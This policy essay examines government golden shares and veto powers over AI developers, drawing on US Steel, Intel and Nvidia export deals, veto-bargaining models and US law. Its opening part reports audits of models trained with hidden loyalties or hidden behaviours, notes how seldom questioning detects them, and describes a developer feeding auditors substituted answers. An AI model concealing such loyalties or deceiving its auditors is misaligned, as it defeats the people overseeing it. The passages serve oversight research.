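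The researchers then tried five questioning techniques, collecting 30 answers from each model for each technique at each level of the auditors' prior knowledge. None of the techniques found the loyalty when the auditors knew only that a model might have one, or when they knew which circumstances would trigger it. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. A real auditor would rarely start with the name, although the developer's chief executive would be an obvious one to try.

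Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read 100 randomly chosen conversations from a training set and rated how worrying each was. When the researchers had planted harmful examples in 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When they had planted only about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but one suspicious conversation could be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger caution that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data, and they did not test white-box methods.

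*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection of test models, gives somewhat more encouraging results. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which automatically generated many varied prompts.

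Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model to hide its behaviour. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real secret loyalty would resemble, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a model has none.

The evidence is less clear on how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model. In *AuditBench*, white-box tools did worse than the best questioning tools. But *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on defending models against hidden loyalties, finds that white-box methods can often detect tampering that questioning misses. The value of access probably depends on what an auditor needs to find. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that gives its auditor a model's answer to one question as its answer to another, and access to the model's internal workings was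 decisive for detecting this deception.

That kind of deception could help a chief executive pass an inspection. An auditor who sends questions over the internet has to trust that the company is running the right model and returning its real answers. *AI Integrity* recommends black-box and white-box tests at every stage of training, with cryptographically signed records of each version so that auditors can detect unauthorised changes. These checks require regular access to the company's systems, which a golden share does not provide if it carries only a right to refuse.

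### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could provide some of that access. In March 2026, before Amodei and Altman made their pledges that September, Anthropic let a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spend three weeks probing part of the system it uses to monitor its own agents. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that such work is feasible and valuable, although the exercise covered only a narrow range of activity.

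The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion was more restricted. Three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues note that they could not question the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers learned about one serious incident, but OpenAI largely decided what they could examine.

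After the September pledges, companies and evaluators began negotiating over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want approval over whole reports and removed only confidential information. Protecting trade secrets is legitimate, but the same information can be necessary for judging how dangerous a model is.

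Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. One of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make an evaluator's job harder whatever the reason for the dismissals.

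Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and to publish a detailed report at least every three months. A senior employee would have to respond to their findings. The evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and to a government body if the company still failed to deal with them.

Outsiders would learn far more about internal deployment and training from this arrangement than from an ownership veto. Its weakness is that the chief executive can narrow the evaluators' access or end a voluntary agreement, and the senior employee who receives their findings may report to him. The board might then have to confront him, as OpenAI's did in 2023. If the chief executive seeks power, evaluators need a legal right to enter the company and a way to report directly to people he does not control.

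### Extending the veto to training and deployment

Supporters of a veto could reply that it only needs to cover more decisions. A charter or statute could extend it to training, internal use and release, much as Amodei proposed in November. The chief executive could then no longer lawfully use an unexamined model inside the company. Employees who discovered a secret training run could report a clear breach of the law, whereas today they might have only a suspicion about their employer's motives.

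An extended veto would therefore stop more misuse, but officials could still unknowingly approve a model with a hidden loyalty. They would also have to decide how large a change needed their consent. If they reviewed only major training runs, a chief executive might make his changes in a smaller one, but reviewing every adjustment would make officials part of the company's daily management.

Requiring consent more often would also give the government more leverage. Suppose that over five years a developer proposes one merger, but carries out three major training runs and four releases each year. The ownership veto would give officials one occasion to ask for something in return for consent, and the extended veto would add another 35. Officials might not have to refuse consent, since a delay of several weeks can be expensive for a company whose competitors are only a few months behind.

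A published standard would make it easier to tell a safety requirement from a political favour. But Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the Trump administration decided to keep even its framework for voluntary model reviews private and briefed only a handful of companies on it. Adam Thierer called the result a "de facto licensing regime". That is a hostile description of a voluntary scheme, but his concern about secrecy would be more serious if companies needed government consent to operate.

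The government may also be selective about the loyalties it looks for in a model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the executive branch has every reason to detect a model that favours its developer, but no such reason to look for hidden objectives that favour the branch's own leaders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, two of the bodies best placed to test models, both belong to that branch. An extended veto held by the same branch could therefore protect well against a developer's disloyal chief executive but poorly against a disloyal president.

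Legislators could reduce this problem by separating the power to inspect a developer from the power to refuse consent. Embedded evaluators could report their findings to Congress as well as to the agency, and the law could require the agency to get a judge's approval before stopping a training run. These rules wouldn't guarantee that the evaluators found a secret loyalty. But if a president ignored a secret loyalty, or used a false accusation to pressure a company, other officials would have access to the same evidence.

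## The US Steel golden share, a veto held by the president in person

In June 2025 the United States government obtained a golden share in US Steel, and the company's charter gives the veto to Donald Trump by name. That charter is the closest American model for an ownership veto over an AI developer.

Trump demanded the golden share as a condition of letting Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, take over US Steel. Nippon announced the purchase in December 2023, and President Biden blocked it shortly before he left office. Trump had also promised to block it, but he approved it on 13 June 2025. His order, the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, relies on section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president stop a foreign takeover that threatens national security. The companies had to sign a national security agreement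 with the government before they could merge. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) reports that the risk of a permanent block pushed Nippon to promise more investment and accept the golden share.

### What the charter gives the government

US Steel filed its new charter with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. The charter creates one share of Class G preferred stock, which carries no financial stake. Its holder may appoint one director. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) lists many of the acts that need written consent, and S&P Global (2025) adds exact dates and exceptions. Together with the Associated Press and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*, they show that US Steel needs consent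 to:

- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad
- close, idle or sell a plant before 18 June 2035, or before 18 June 2027 for the Granite City plant in Illinois (with exceptions for temporary idling and natural disasters)
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States
- cut employees' base salaries before the end of 2030
- reduce, waive or delay $10.8 billion of promised investment
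- buy an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers
- merge or consolidate with another company
- make material changes to where it gets its steel and raw materials, unless domestic supplies are inadequate or imports would speed up a transfer of technology
- take certain decisions on trade, and on labour and sourcing outside the country.

The list may be incomplete, because the government and the companies have not published the full national security agreement. S&P Global reports one term that flatly prohibits US Steel from selling steel on the open market at an average price below 85% of the market index over any six-month period.

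The share has no end date, but several of its powers do. Nippon has to make the promised investment by the end of 2028, the salary clause expires two years later, and after June 2035 US Steel can close a plant without the president's consent. The veto will then mostly protect the company's name, location and independence.

If US Steel acts without consent, the charter makes the act "null and void ab initio", so legally it never happened. This is stronger than a fine, because a buyer who paid for a plant would not own it.

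Much of this arrangement has precedent. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that it resembles what the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers, often demands. In its 2023 report to Congress, CFIUS listed government-approved directors and guaranteed supplies among its usual conditions. But Plotinsky knew of no earlier case in which a company had issued stock to the government or promised capital spending as part of such a deal.

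### The clause that names Trump

While Trump is president, each act on the list requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, it requires the consent of the CFIUS monitoring agencies ("CMAs"), here the Treasury and Commerce departments.

The White House has described the clause differently. It told the Associated Press that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is". An official also told CNBC, in the report that Newsio carried, that future presidents could take over the veto themselves or name someone to hold it. The published charter does not support this. Suppose US Steel wants to move its headquarters:

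In 2027, Trump or his designee has to sign. In February 2029, under a new president, the Treasury and Commerce departments have to sign, and the new president's signature is not enough.

The unpublished agreement could contain something closer to the White House's version, but a press statement cannot amend a charter.

A veto can belong to a named person or to an office, whoever occupies it. The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With “Golden Share”* mentions two special shares that belong to governments, Britain's in the arms maker BAE Systems and Brazil's in the aircraft maker Embraer. The US Steel veto is partly personal and partly official, because Trump loses it when he leaves office but no later president inherits it in the same form.

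Stephen Heifetz, who used to work on CFIUS reviews, thinks the difference may be mostly symbolic because both departments answer to the president. A future president could indeed tell the two secretaries what to do, but if they objected, the president would have to persuade or dismiss them, probably in public, whereas Trump needs only his own signature.

### The letter of 20 November 2025

Five months after the takeover, Trump designated William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, to exercise the consent rights (Trump 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*). In the same letter, he appointed David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, as the Class G director. Both men serve for as long as they work for the government, unless Trump directs otherwise.

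The companies had announced that this seat would go to an "independent director". Shapiro may well be independent of Nippon, but he works for a department that Trump controls.

The letter also leaves some doubt about who owns the share. U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (June 2025) said that the company would issue it "to the U.S. Government". *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, by the law firm Weil, described a share for "the President or his designee". In his letter, Trump writes "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock". The wording may just be loose, but who owns the share matters after he leaves office. The charter then moves the consent rights to the two departments, which would end Kimmitt's role as designee. Shapiro's appointment depends on his government job, so under the letter's terms he could keep his seat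 until the new holder of the share, whoever that is, replaces him.

The charter has apparently changed too. The company filed its Fifth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation in June 2025, but Trump's letter cites a Sixth. BamSEC's index of the company's filings, *United States Steel Corporation*, lists the Fifth but not the Sixth, possibly because US Steel's shares no longer trade publicly. The letter shows that the revised charter keeps the designee and the director, but not whether it keeps the clause naming Trump.

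### What naming a person changes

Published accounts of the consent clause mention no duty to explain a refusal. Federal agencies usually must give reasons, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. But in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an agency under that act. A company could therefore challenge an unexplained refusal from the Treasury and Commerce departments more easily than one from Trump. Even then, the government might reply that it was using a shareholder's right rather than regulating. Kimmitt's position is harder to classify, since he works for an agency but uses the president's authority.

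If Trump refused consent, US Steel and Nippon would be the obvious plaintiffs, but both accepted the veto and need the administration's goodwill. If he wrongly gave consent, it is hard to see who could sue. Workers at a plant that closed with his approval would have no obvious right under the charter, and their union did not sign the agreement. In June 2025 the United Steelworkers said they still did not know key parts of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025).

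Congress can question cabinet secretaries and cut their departments' budgets, but it has much less control over a president's personal decisions. Trump's letter giving the power to Kimmitt makes oversight easier, perhaps unintentionally, because Kimmitt holds a post that requires Senate confirmation and a committee could ask him to explain what he approved and refused. But Trump could take the power back with another letter, and the agreement would still be unpublished when legislators questioned Kimmitt.

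### The administration's defence and the legal objections

The administration defends the share mainly by pointing to investment and jobs. In June 2025, U.S. Steel promised about $11 billion of spending by 2028 and more than 100,000 jobs protected or created. The jobs figure comes from a study the company commissioned and includes jobs at suppliers and in the wider economy. A year later, RealClearPennsylvania's *The Arsenal of Democracy Is Only as Strong as Its Steel* (2026) reported that Nippon had paid union workers $5,000 bonuses and sent nearly 50 experts to American sites. It also argues on security grounds that a country unable to produce steel cannot build ships and tanks, and that China's subsidies have weakened American producers.

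These are real benefits, but the share explains only some of them. Nippon made its promises because the president could block the takeover, a power he had before the share existed. The share makes those promises harder to break, but a conventional agreement with the two departments might have done the same without naming an individual.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describes the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out". Asked in June 2026 whether the government had exercised the share, he said "A little bit", then indicated that the two sides had agreed, so formal use was unnecessary, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. The company's chief executive, David Burritt, called the share "fantastic" in April and said it had not changed his strategy, Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) reports.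 Burritt would need Trump's approval to close a plant, so his praise is weak evidence. In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, however, he contradicts Trump's claim to have vetoed the closure of Granite City.

The union's president, David McCall, objected in 2025 that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". The share also became awkward for Trump when the union's contract came up for renewal, because a president who can forbid pay cuts and closures may be blamed for them. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that the security agreement complicated negotiations at US Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs. U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel and United Steelworkers Reach Tentative Agreement* (2026) announced that the company and the union had reached a tentative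 four-year agreement on 19 November, covering about 11,200 workers. There is no public sign that Trump or Kimmitt formally used the veto in the talks.

The Deep Dive raises the legal objection that a permanent share stretches section 721, and contrasts it with the government's temporary stake in General Motors during the financial crisis. It also cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills. That comparison is fairly weak, because Trump, unlike Truman, relied on a statute and had the companies' agreement. A better objection is that the veto covers the company's name and base salaries, whose connection to national security is unclear.

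Nobody appears to have brought that question to court by early December 2026. The Deep Dive also predicted that shareholders would sue the directors for accepting the share, but since the takeover US Steel has had only one ordinary shareholder, Nippon's American subsidiary. An AI developer with thousands of outside investors would be much more exposed to such a lawsuit.

### What an AI developer's charter could copy

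Section 721 applies to foreign investment, so the US government could not use it to demand a golden share from a developer with only American investors. It would need a foreign investor, a new statute or the company's agreement. If it obtained a golden share, it could adapt most of US Steel's clauses.

| US Steel clause | What it could cover at an AI developer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
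| Headquarters and legal home | A move of the company abroad | Researchers who leave for a foreign competitor |
| Transfer of production or jobs | Training models or storing their weights in foreign data centres | Theft of the weights |
| Closing, idling or selling plants | Closing, idling or selling data centres | Computing capacity that the developer rents |
| Promised investment | Cuts to spending on computing or safety research | Whether the spending achieves anything |
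| Acquisitions and mergers | Purchases of competitors, or a merger of two leading developers | Partnerships that involve no purchase |
| Sourcing of materials | A change of chip supplier | What the developer does with the chips |
| Base salaries | Pay cuts for staff, including safety researchers | Dismissals |
| One government director | A view of what managers tell the board | Anything managers keep from the board |

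The director might be the most useful of these, because an ownership veto otherwise gives the government little information about a developer's internal work. The rule that makes unauthorised acts void would work well against a merger but could not bring back weights that had already left the country.

Drafters could also copy a restriction on who may exercise the veto. Under US Steel's charter, Trump's designee cannot be affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace the company's management. An AI developer's charter could bar anyone with a financial interest in a competitor. It could also give the veto to an office and require written reasons for each refusal, which would avoid the main problems with the clause that names Trump.

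Some of the clauses would be dangerous to copy unchanged for AI developers, because they prevent a company from cutting back without the president's consent. Trump wanted US Steel to keep its plants open and its investment on schedule. An AI developer may need to stop work for safety reasons, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November. If Anthropic's charter had required consent to idle data centres or postpone promised spending, that delay might have needed Trump's approval. The exception for temporary idling might have covered a few weeks, but probably not a year-long pause. Under such clauses, a president who wanted faster AI development could lawfully stop a developer from slowing down.

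## How a right to refuse becomes power to direct a firm

A veto over closures or spending cuts is close to a command, because the company must keep operating or spending whenever the president refuses. Most vetoes cover new steps, and these seem to give the holder much less power, since a refusal leaves things as they are. Political scientists have worked out how much a holder can gain from this kind of veto, mostly by studying American presidents and the bills Congress sends them. Their models help explain when a government that can only refuse ends up directing a firm.

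### What a veto achieves in one decision

In the standard model, from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal and the other accepts or refuses it. If it refuses, the status quo continues.

Suppose a developer has all its computing capacity at home and wants to move 50% of it abroad. An official with a veto would prefer 10%, and he judges any other figure by its distance from that. He dislikes 0% and 20% equally, so he will accept anything in between.

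The status quo is 0%, the official's ideal is 10% and the developer's is 50%. The official accepts anything up to 20%, so the developer proposes 20%.

The veto reduced the move from 50% to 20% even though the official never used it. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) concludes that a veto's power cannot be judged from how often it is used. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark that the government had used its US Steel share only "a little bit" is therefore poor evidence that the share has little effect.

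But the official in this example is no better off than under the status quo, because 20% is as far from his ideal as 0%. He cannot get the 10% he wants, since only the developer makes proposals, and he cannot ask for something unrelated, such as a factory. His veto only protects him from changes he dislikes.

### What gives the holder more power

According to Cameron and McCarty, the political scientist David Primo showed in 2002 that repeated bargaining alone does not change the outcome. If each side knows exactly what the other wants, the developer knows that the official will accept 20% in the end, so it never has to offer him a better deal, even if it has to keep coming back.

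Repeated dealings matter when the firm is unsure what the official will accept. In his 2000 book *Veto Bargaining*, Charles Cameron showed that a president may veto a bill he likes to seem tougher and get a better one. Nolan McCarty found that this also works across separate issues, and that Congress may make concessions early in a president's term to stop him from building such a reputation. A president's threat to veto a bill he would sign can work too. A developer that needs consent for a dozen releases is in a similar position to Congress, and might give way on the first to avoid trouble over the rest.

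The model also covers only one issue at a time. An official gains much more if he can attach unrelated demands, as when a government approves a merger in return for a factory. Delay can work as well as refusal, and he may not have to give a reason for it. If the veto covers a decision to stop production, as at US Steel, he doesn't need to bargain at all, because refusing keeps the plant running.

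### When a firm gives in

A firm that receives a demand can compare the cost of meeting it with the expected cost of saying no. Let *C* be the cost of the concession, *V* the value of consent to the firm, and *p* the chance of refusal if the firm does not concede. If the firm trusts the official to keep his side of the bargain, and cares only about average results:

> The firm concedes if *C* < *p* × *V*

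Suppose consent to release a new model is worth $2 billion to a developer. An official hints that approval would be easier if the developer built its next data centre in a state where his party faces a close election, which would add $300 million to the cost. The developer will build there if it thinks that declining carries more than a 15% chance of being refused consent, because the expected loss would then exceed $300 million. At a 25% chance, declining has an expected cost of $500 million, so the developer builds there, while at 10% the expected cost is $200 million and it declines.

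Now suppose a rival can release a similar model without waiting for consent. A developer refused consent would lose customers as well as sales, so consent might be worth $4 billion to it. At that value, the break-even chance falls to 7.5%.

| Chance of refusal (*p*) | Expected cost of saying no, without an unblocked rival | Expected cost of saying no, with an unblocked rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million: the firm says no | $200 million: the firm says no |
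| 10% | $200 million: the firm says no | $400 million: the firm concedes |
| 25% | $500 million: the firm concedes | $1 billion: the firm concedes |

A developer that would otherwise ignore a threat of refusal gives in to it when a competitor is free to go ahead. An official who can treat firms differently has more leverage than one who must apply the same rule to all of them, because a delay hurts a developer less when its competitors are delayed too. A foreign rival makes consent more valuable to the developer, but it may also make the official reluctant to refuse, since his own country would fall behind.

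The same calculation applies to delay. If each week of waiting costs the developer $50 million, a guaranteed seven-week delay costs $350 million, and the data centre is again the cheaper choice.

### Granite City: a refusal that kept a plant working

US Steel's charter requires consent to idle a plant, and the first known test of this requirement came within three months. The company had stopped making steel at Granite City, Illinois, in 2023, but about 800 people still worked there, processing steel slabs from elsewhere. In early September 2025, US Steel told them this work would end in November.

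The company planned to keep paying the workers. A spokesperson said it would keep the plant in an operational state, with no layoffs, according to Manufacturing Dive. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Lutnick then telephoned the chief executive, David Burritt, to say that he would not allow the work to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. Lutnick publicly called paying people at a plant that wasn't operating "nonsense".

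On 19 September US Steel reversed its decision and said it would supply slabs to Granite City indefinitely. Three days later, the White House said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (Associated Press, *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision*, 2025).

US Steel had little reason to resist. An unauthorised closure would have had no legal effect, and the company was going to pay the workers anyway, so *p* was high and *C* was probably modest. The company might have argued that a plant with a full staff was not idle, but a telephone call settled the matter before anyone had to interpret the charter.

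In December 2025 the company went further and began restarting one of the plant's two blast furnaces. By 30 March 2026 the furnace was producing steel and the company had hired about 400 people to support it, according to U.S. Steel (2026). The company attributed the restart to customer demand and ordinary planning. The White House wants credit for saving the plant, and Burritt, who disputes that Trump vetoed anything, has reasons to look independent. A local congresswoman, Nikki Budzinski, also attributed the September reversal to pressure from her side, as Transport Topics reports. The threat very probably kept slabs going to the plant, but there is much less evidence that it caused the furnace restart.

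The workers have not relied on the president's veto since then. In Portside, Alvin Velazquez, a professor of labour law, calls it "a wild card" in the hands of a president who does not define himself by support for unions. The veto also doesn't stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants. In its tentative contract of November 2026, the union obtained a promise of $4.5 billion of investment at union sites. The union says this promise offers more security than the government's agreement alone (WPXI, *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract*, 2026).

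### Intel: a stake in return for money already awarded

The government had leverage over Intel, despite having no veto, because it was withholding money the chipmaker needed. The Biden administration had awarded Intel about $11 billion under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip production. Intel had received only $2.2 billion when Trump attacked the act in March 2025 and his administration held back the rest. Company records from a shareholder lawsuit became public in November 2026 and show what happened in August 2025. The dates below come mainly from Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which relays reporting by WIRED, and from a highly critical Los Angeles Times column, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026).

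- 7 August: Trump demands that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies.
- 11 August: Tan meets Trump at the White House. Trump later says he asked for 10% of Intel and Tan agreed to consider it.
- 18 August: David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, telephones Intel's chief financial officer and offers to release the grants in return for about a tenth of the company.
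- 20 August: the department sends formal terms, and Intel's directors say they would prefer to renegotiate the voting rules.
- 22 August: Intel signs.
- 27 August: Intel receives $5.7 billion and issues the first shares.

Shapiro appears to be the official Trump later appointed to US Steel's board. According to Intel's notes, he warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but that he could not predict the consequences and that the directors should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. Fortune (2025) reports that on the day Intel signed, Trump said of Tan that "he walked in wanting to keep his job".

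Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump's Backing* (2025) gives a friendlier account, relaying Lutnick's claim that Tan had not wanted the grants and agreed when Trump proposed equity instead. Intel's lawyers also say that there was some negotiation and that the deal benefited the company.

The size of the concession suggests that the grants alone did not persuade Intel's directors. Intel agreed to issue up to 433 million shares, worth about $10.7 billion at the 22 August closing price of $24.80 (Fortune, 2025), while the government agreed to release $8.9 billion. Even if refusal had been certain, *C* would have exceeded *p* × *V*.

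The directors may still have accepted for several reasons. The share price may already have included investors' hopes of government support, in which case the concession cost less than it appeared to. The government also released Intel from many of its obligations under the grants. But the administration, which had just demanded the chief executive's resignation, had also warned the directors of unspecified consequences. They probably accepted partly to avoid those consequences.

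The shares give the government limited control. According to Intel's filing of 22 August 2025, the Commerce Department has to vote as the board recommends, except on matters such as a proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The warrants (rights to buy more shares at a fixed price) may matter more. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips, falls below 51% before late August 2030, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At the price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, the government would gain about $10.2 billion by exercising that right, largely at other shareholders' expense. Intel may still sell its foundries, but the government can now make a sale very expensive.

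By that date the original stake was worth $27.1 billion, down from $61.7 billion at the end of June. The administration presents the stake as a triumph for taxpayers, but neither the rise in Intel's share price nor its later fall shows whether the company agreed freely.

### A share of chip sales to China

The chip deal began with a licence requirement. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to export certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H20, to China. In August the two companies agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from those sales, and the government then issued licences. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%.

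A calculation shows why a company would accept. Suppose Nvidia could sell $1 billion of chips that cost it $500 million to make and deliver, but could not legally sell them without a licence. The licence would be worth $500 million in profit and a payment of 15% of revenue would cost $150 million, so Nvidia should pay if it thinks the chance of refusal without payment is above 30%. At 25% of revenue, the threshold would rise to 50%, which is still easy to exceed when the official has already stopped the sales.

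The arrangement initially brought in less money than the headlines suggested. Nvidia told investors in late August 2025 that the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the payment into effect. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October, 15 percent of which is $7.5 million. The total amount Nvidia and AMD have paid is unclear.

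The price of consent rose in December 2025, when Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported into the United States before being sent abroad. Richard Paisner, the shareholder who is suing over the Intel deal, has also sued Nvidia's directors over the payments. Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed that it would follow federal regulations and made no illegal agreement.

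Nvidia still depends on the administration for licences. In November 2026, after Nvidia's board had forced out Jensen Huang as chief executive, Trump publicly urged it to rehire him. The board did so within two weeks of his removal. The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* compares this with the pressure on Intel. There is no public evidence of a threat over licences, but Nvidia's dependence on them gave the directors a reason to listen.

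### Telling a legitimate condition from extraction

Attaching a condition to consent is often sensible. A safety agency that may block a model should be able to approve it once the developer has fixed a dangerous fault. If the agency could only approve or refuse, it would block more releases than necessary. A useful test of a condition is whether it reduces the harm that justified the veto.

| Episode | Harm that justified the government's power | What it demanded | Does the demand reduce the harm? |
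|---|---|---|---|
| Granite City | Loss of domestic steel production | That the plant keep working | Yes, though the plant was only processing slabs |
| Intel | Dependence on foreign chipmaking | About 10% of the company | The shares do little, but the warrants discourage a sale of the foundries |
| Chips for China | Military use of the chips | 15% of revenue | No |

The chip payment clearly fails. A payment to the US Treasury does not make the chips safer if they would strengthen China's army, and if they would not, the government had no security reason to block the sale. Officials did not set aside the revenue for anything that would reduce the danger, which weakens the reply that they were unsure about the risk and that the money compensates the public for it.

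A demand that an AI developer better protect its model's weights would pass if officials feared theft. A demand for a data centre in a contested state or for friendlier answers about the president would fail. A demand for shares would also fail, unless officials could explain how owning them made the model less dangerous.

The test is weaker against demands that sound relevant. "National security" can cover almost anything, and an official could say he needs unrestricted access to a model for testing when he intends to use the model himself. A proper condition can also be abusive if an official imposes it only on a company he dislikes.

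### What American law forbids

The Supreme Court's main recent ruling on informal pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. According to the association, a gun-rights group, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce a third party in order to punish or suppress views they dislike.

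Courts decide whether an official has crossed that line by looking at her authority, her wording, how the listener understood her and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. Several of these factors would suggest that Shapiro's call to Intel crossed it. But *Vullo* protects speech, and the government was asking Intel for shares. The ruling would help a developer more if officials demanded that its chatbot give different political answers, although courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech. Even then, the developer may not receive compensation. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo herself was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

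A separate body of law limits the conditions a government may attach to a benefit, and in disputes over land it closely resembles the test above. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if the public could walk across their property. The officials said the new house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court found no real connection between that concern and the condition, and wrote that without one a building restriction becomes "an out-and-out plan of extortion". Later cases required conditions to be roughly proportional to the harm and extended the rule to demands for money.

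A developer could not simply rely on *Nollan*, which protects owners from having to give up property without compensation to get a building permit. The Supreme Court has not extended that protection to export licences or golden shares, and nobody has a general right to export chips. Intel's position was stronger because the government had already awarded its grants, but the company gave up its claim to them when it signed.

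Exporters have more specific protection. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing a licence application. Both prohibitions cast serious legal doubt on the 15% payment, though the government could argue that the companies paid voluntarily. The tariff of January 2026 takes the form of a tax on imports, perhaps because of these prohibitions.

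An agency also needs a statute that authorises what it does. For the Intel deal, the Commerce Department relies on a provision that lets it enter into such "transactions as may be necessary". But in August 2025 Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal unauthorised.

These limits matter only if someone goes to court. Intel, like US Steel, had accepted its deal, so the challenge came from a shareholder, Paisner, who sued on 10 April 2026. Justia lists the case, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), as a review of an agency's decision. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge will hear it on 10 December, more than fifteen months after the government received its first shares.

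## Permission to release a model: the American interventions of June 2026

The US government had already obtained shares from Intel and a promise of money from Nvidia. In June 2026 officials turned from chipmakers to AI models, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuading OpenAI to limit the launch of its next series. Ten days before the first intervention, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed a general power to veto model releases.

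### Executive Order 14409

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. He put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives, and signed a narrower version on 2 June. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review before release:

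- The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government may choose together which partners get early access.

None of this is compulsory for developers, and the order says that its section on model releases does not authorise a licence or permit requirement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to how much official machinery it created.

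Trump gave his agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework, so it may not have existed when they intervened in June. The disclaimer covers only one section of the order, and another clause preserves any powers departments have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law without breaching the order.

### The letter to Anthropic

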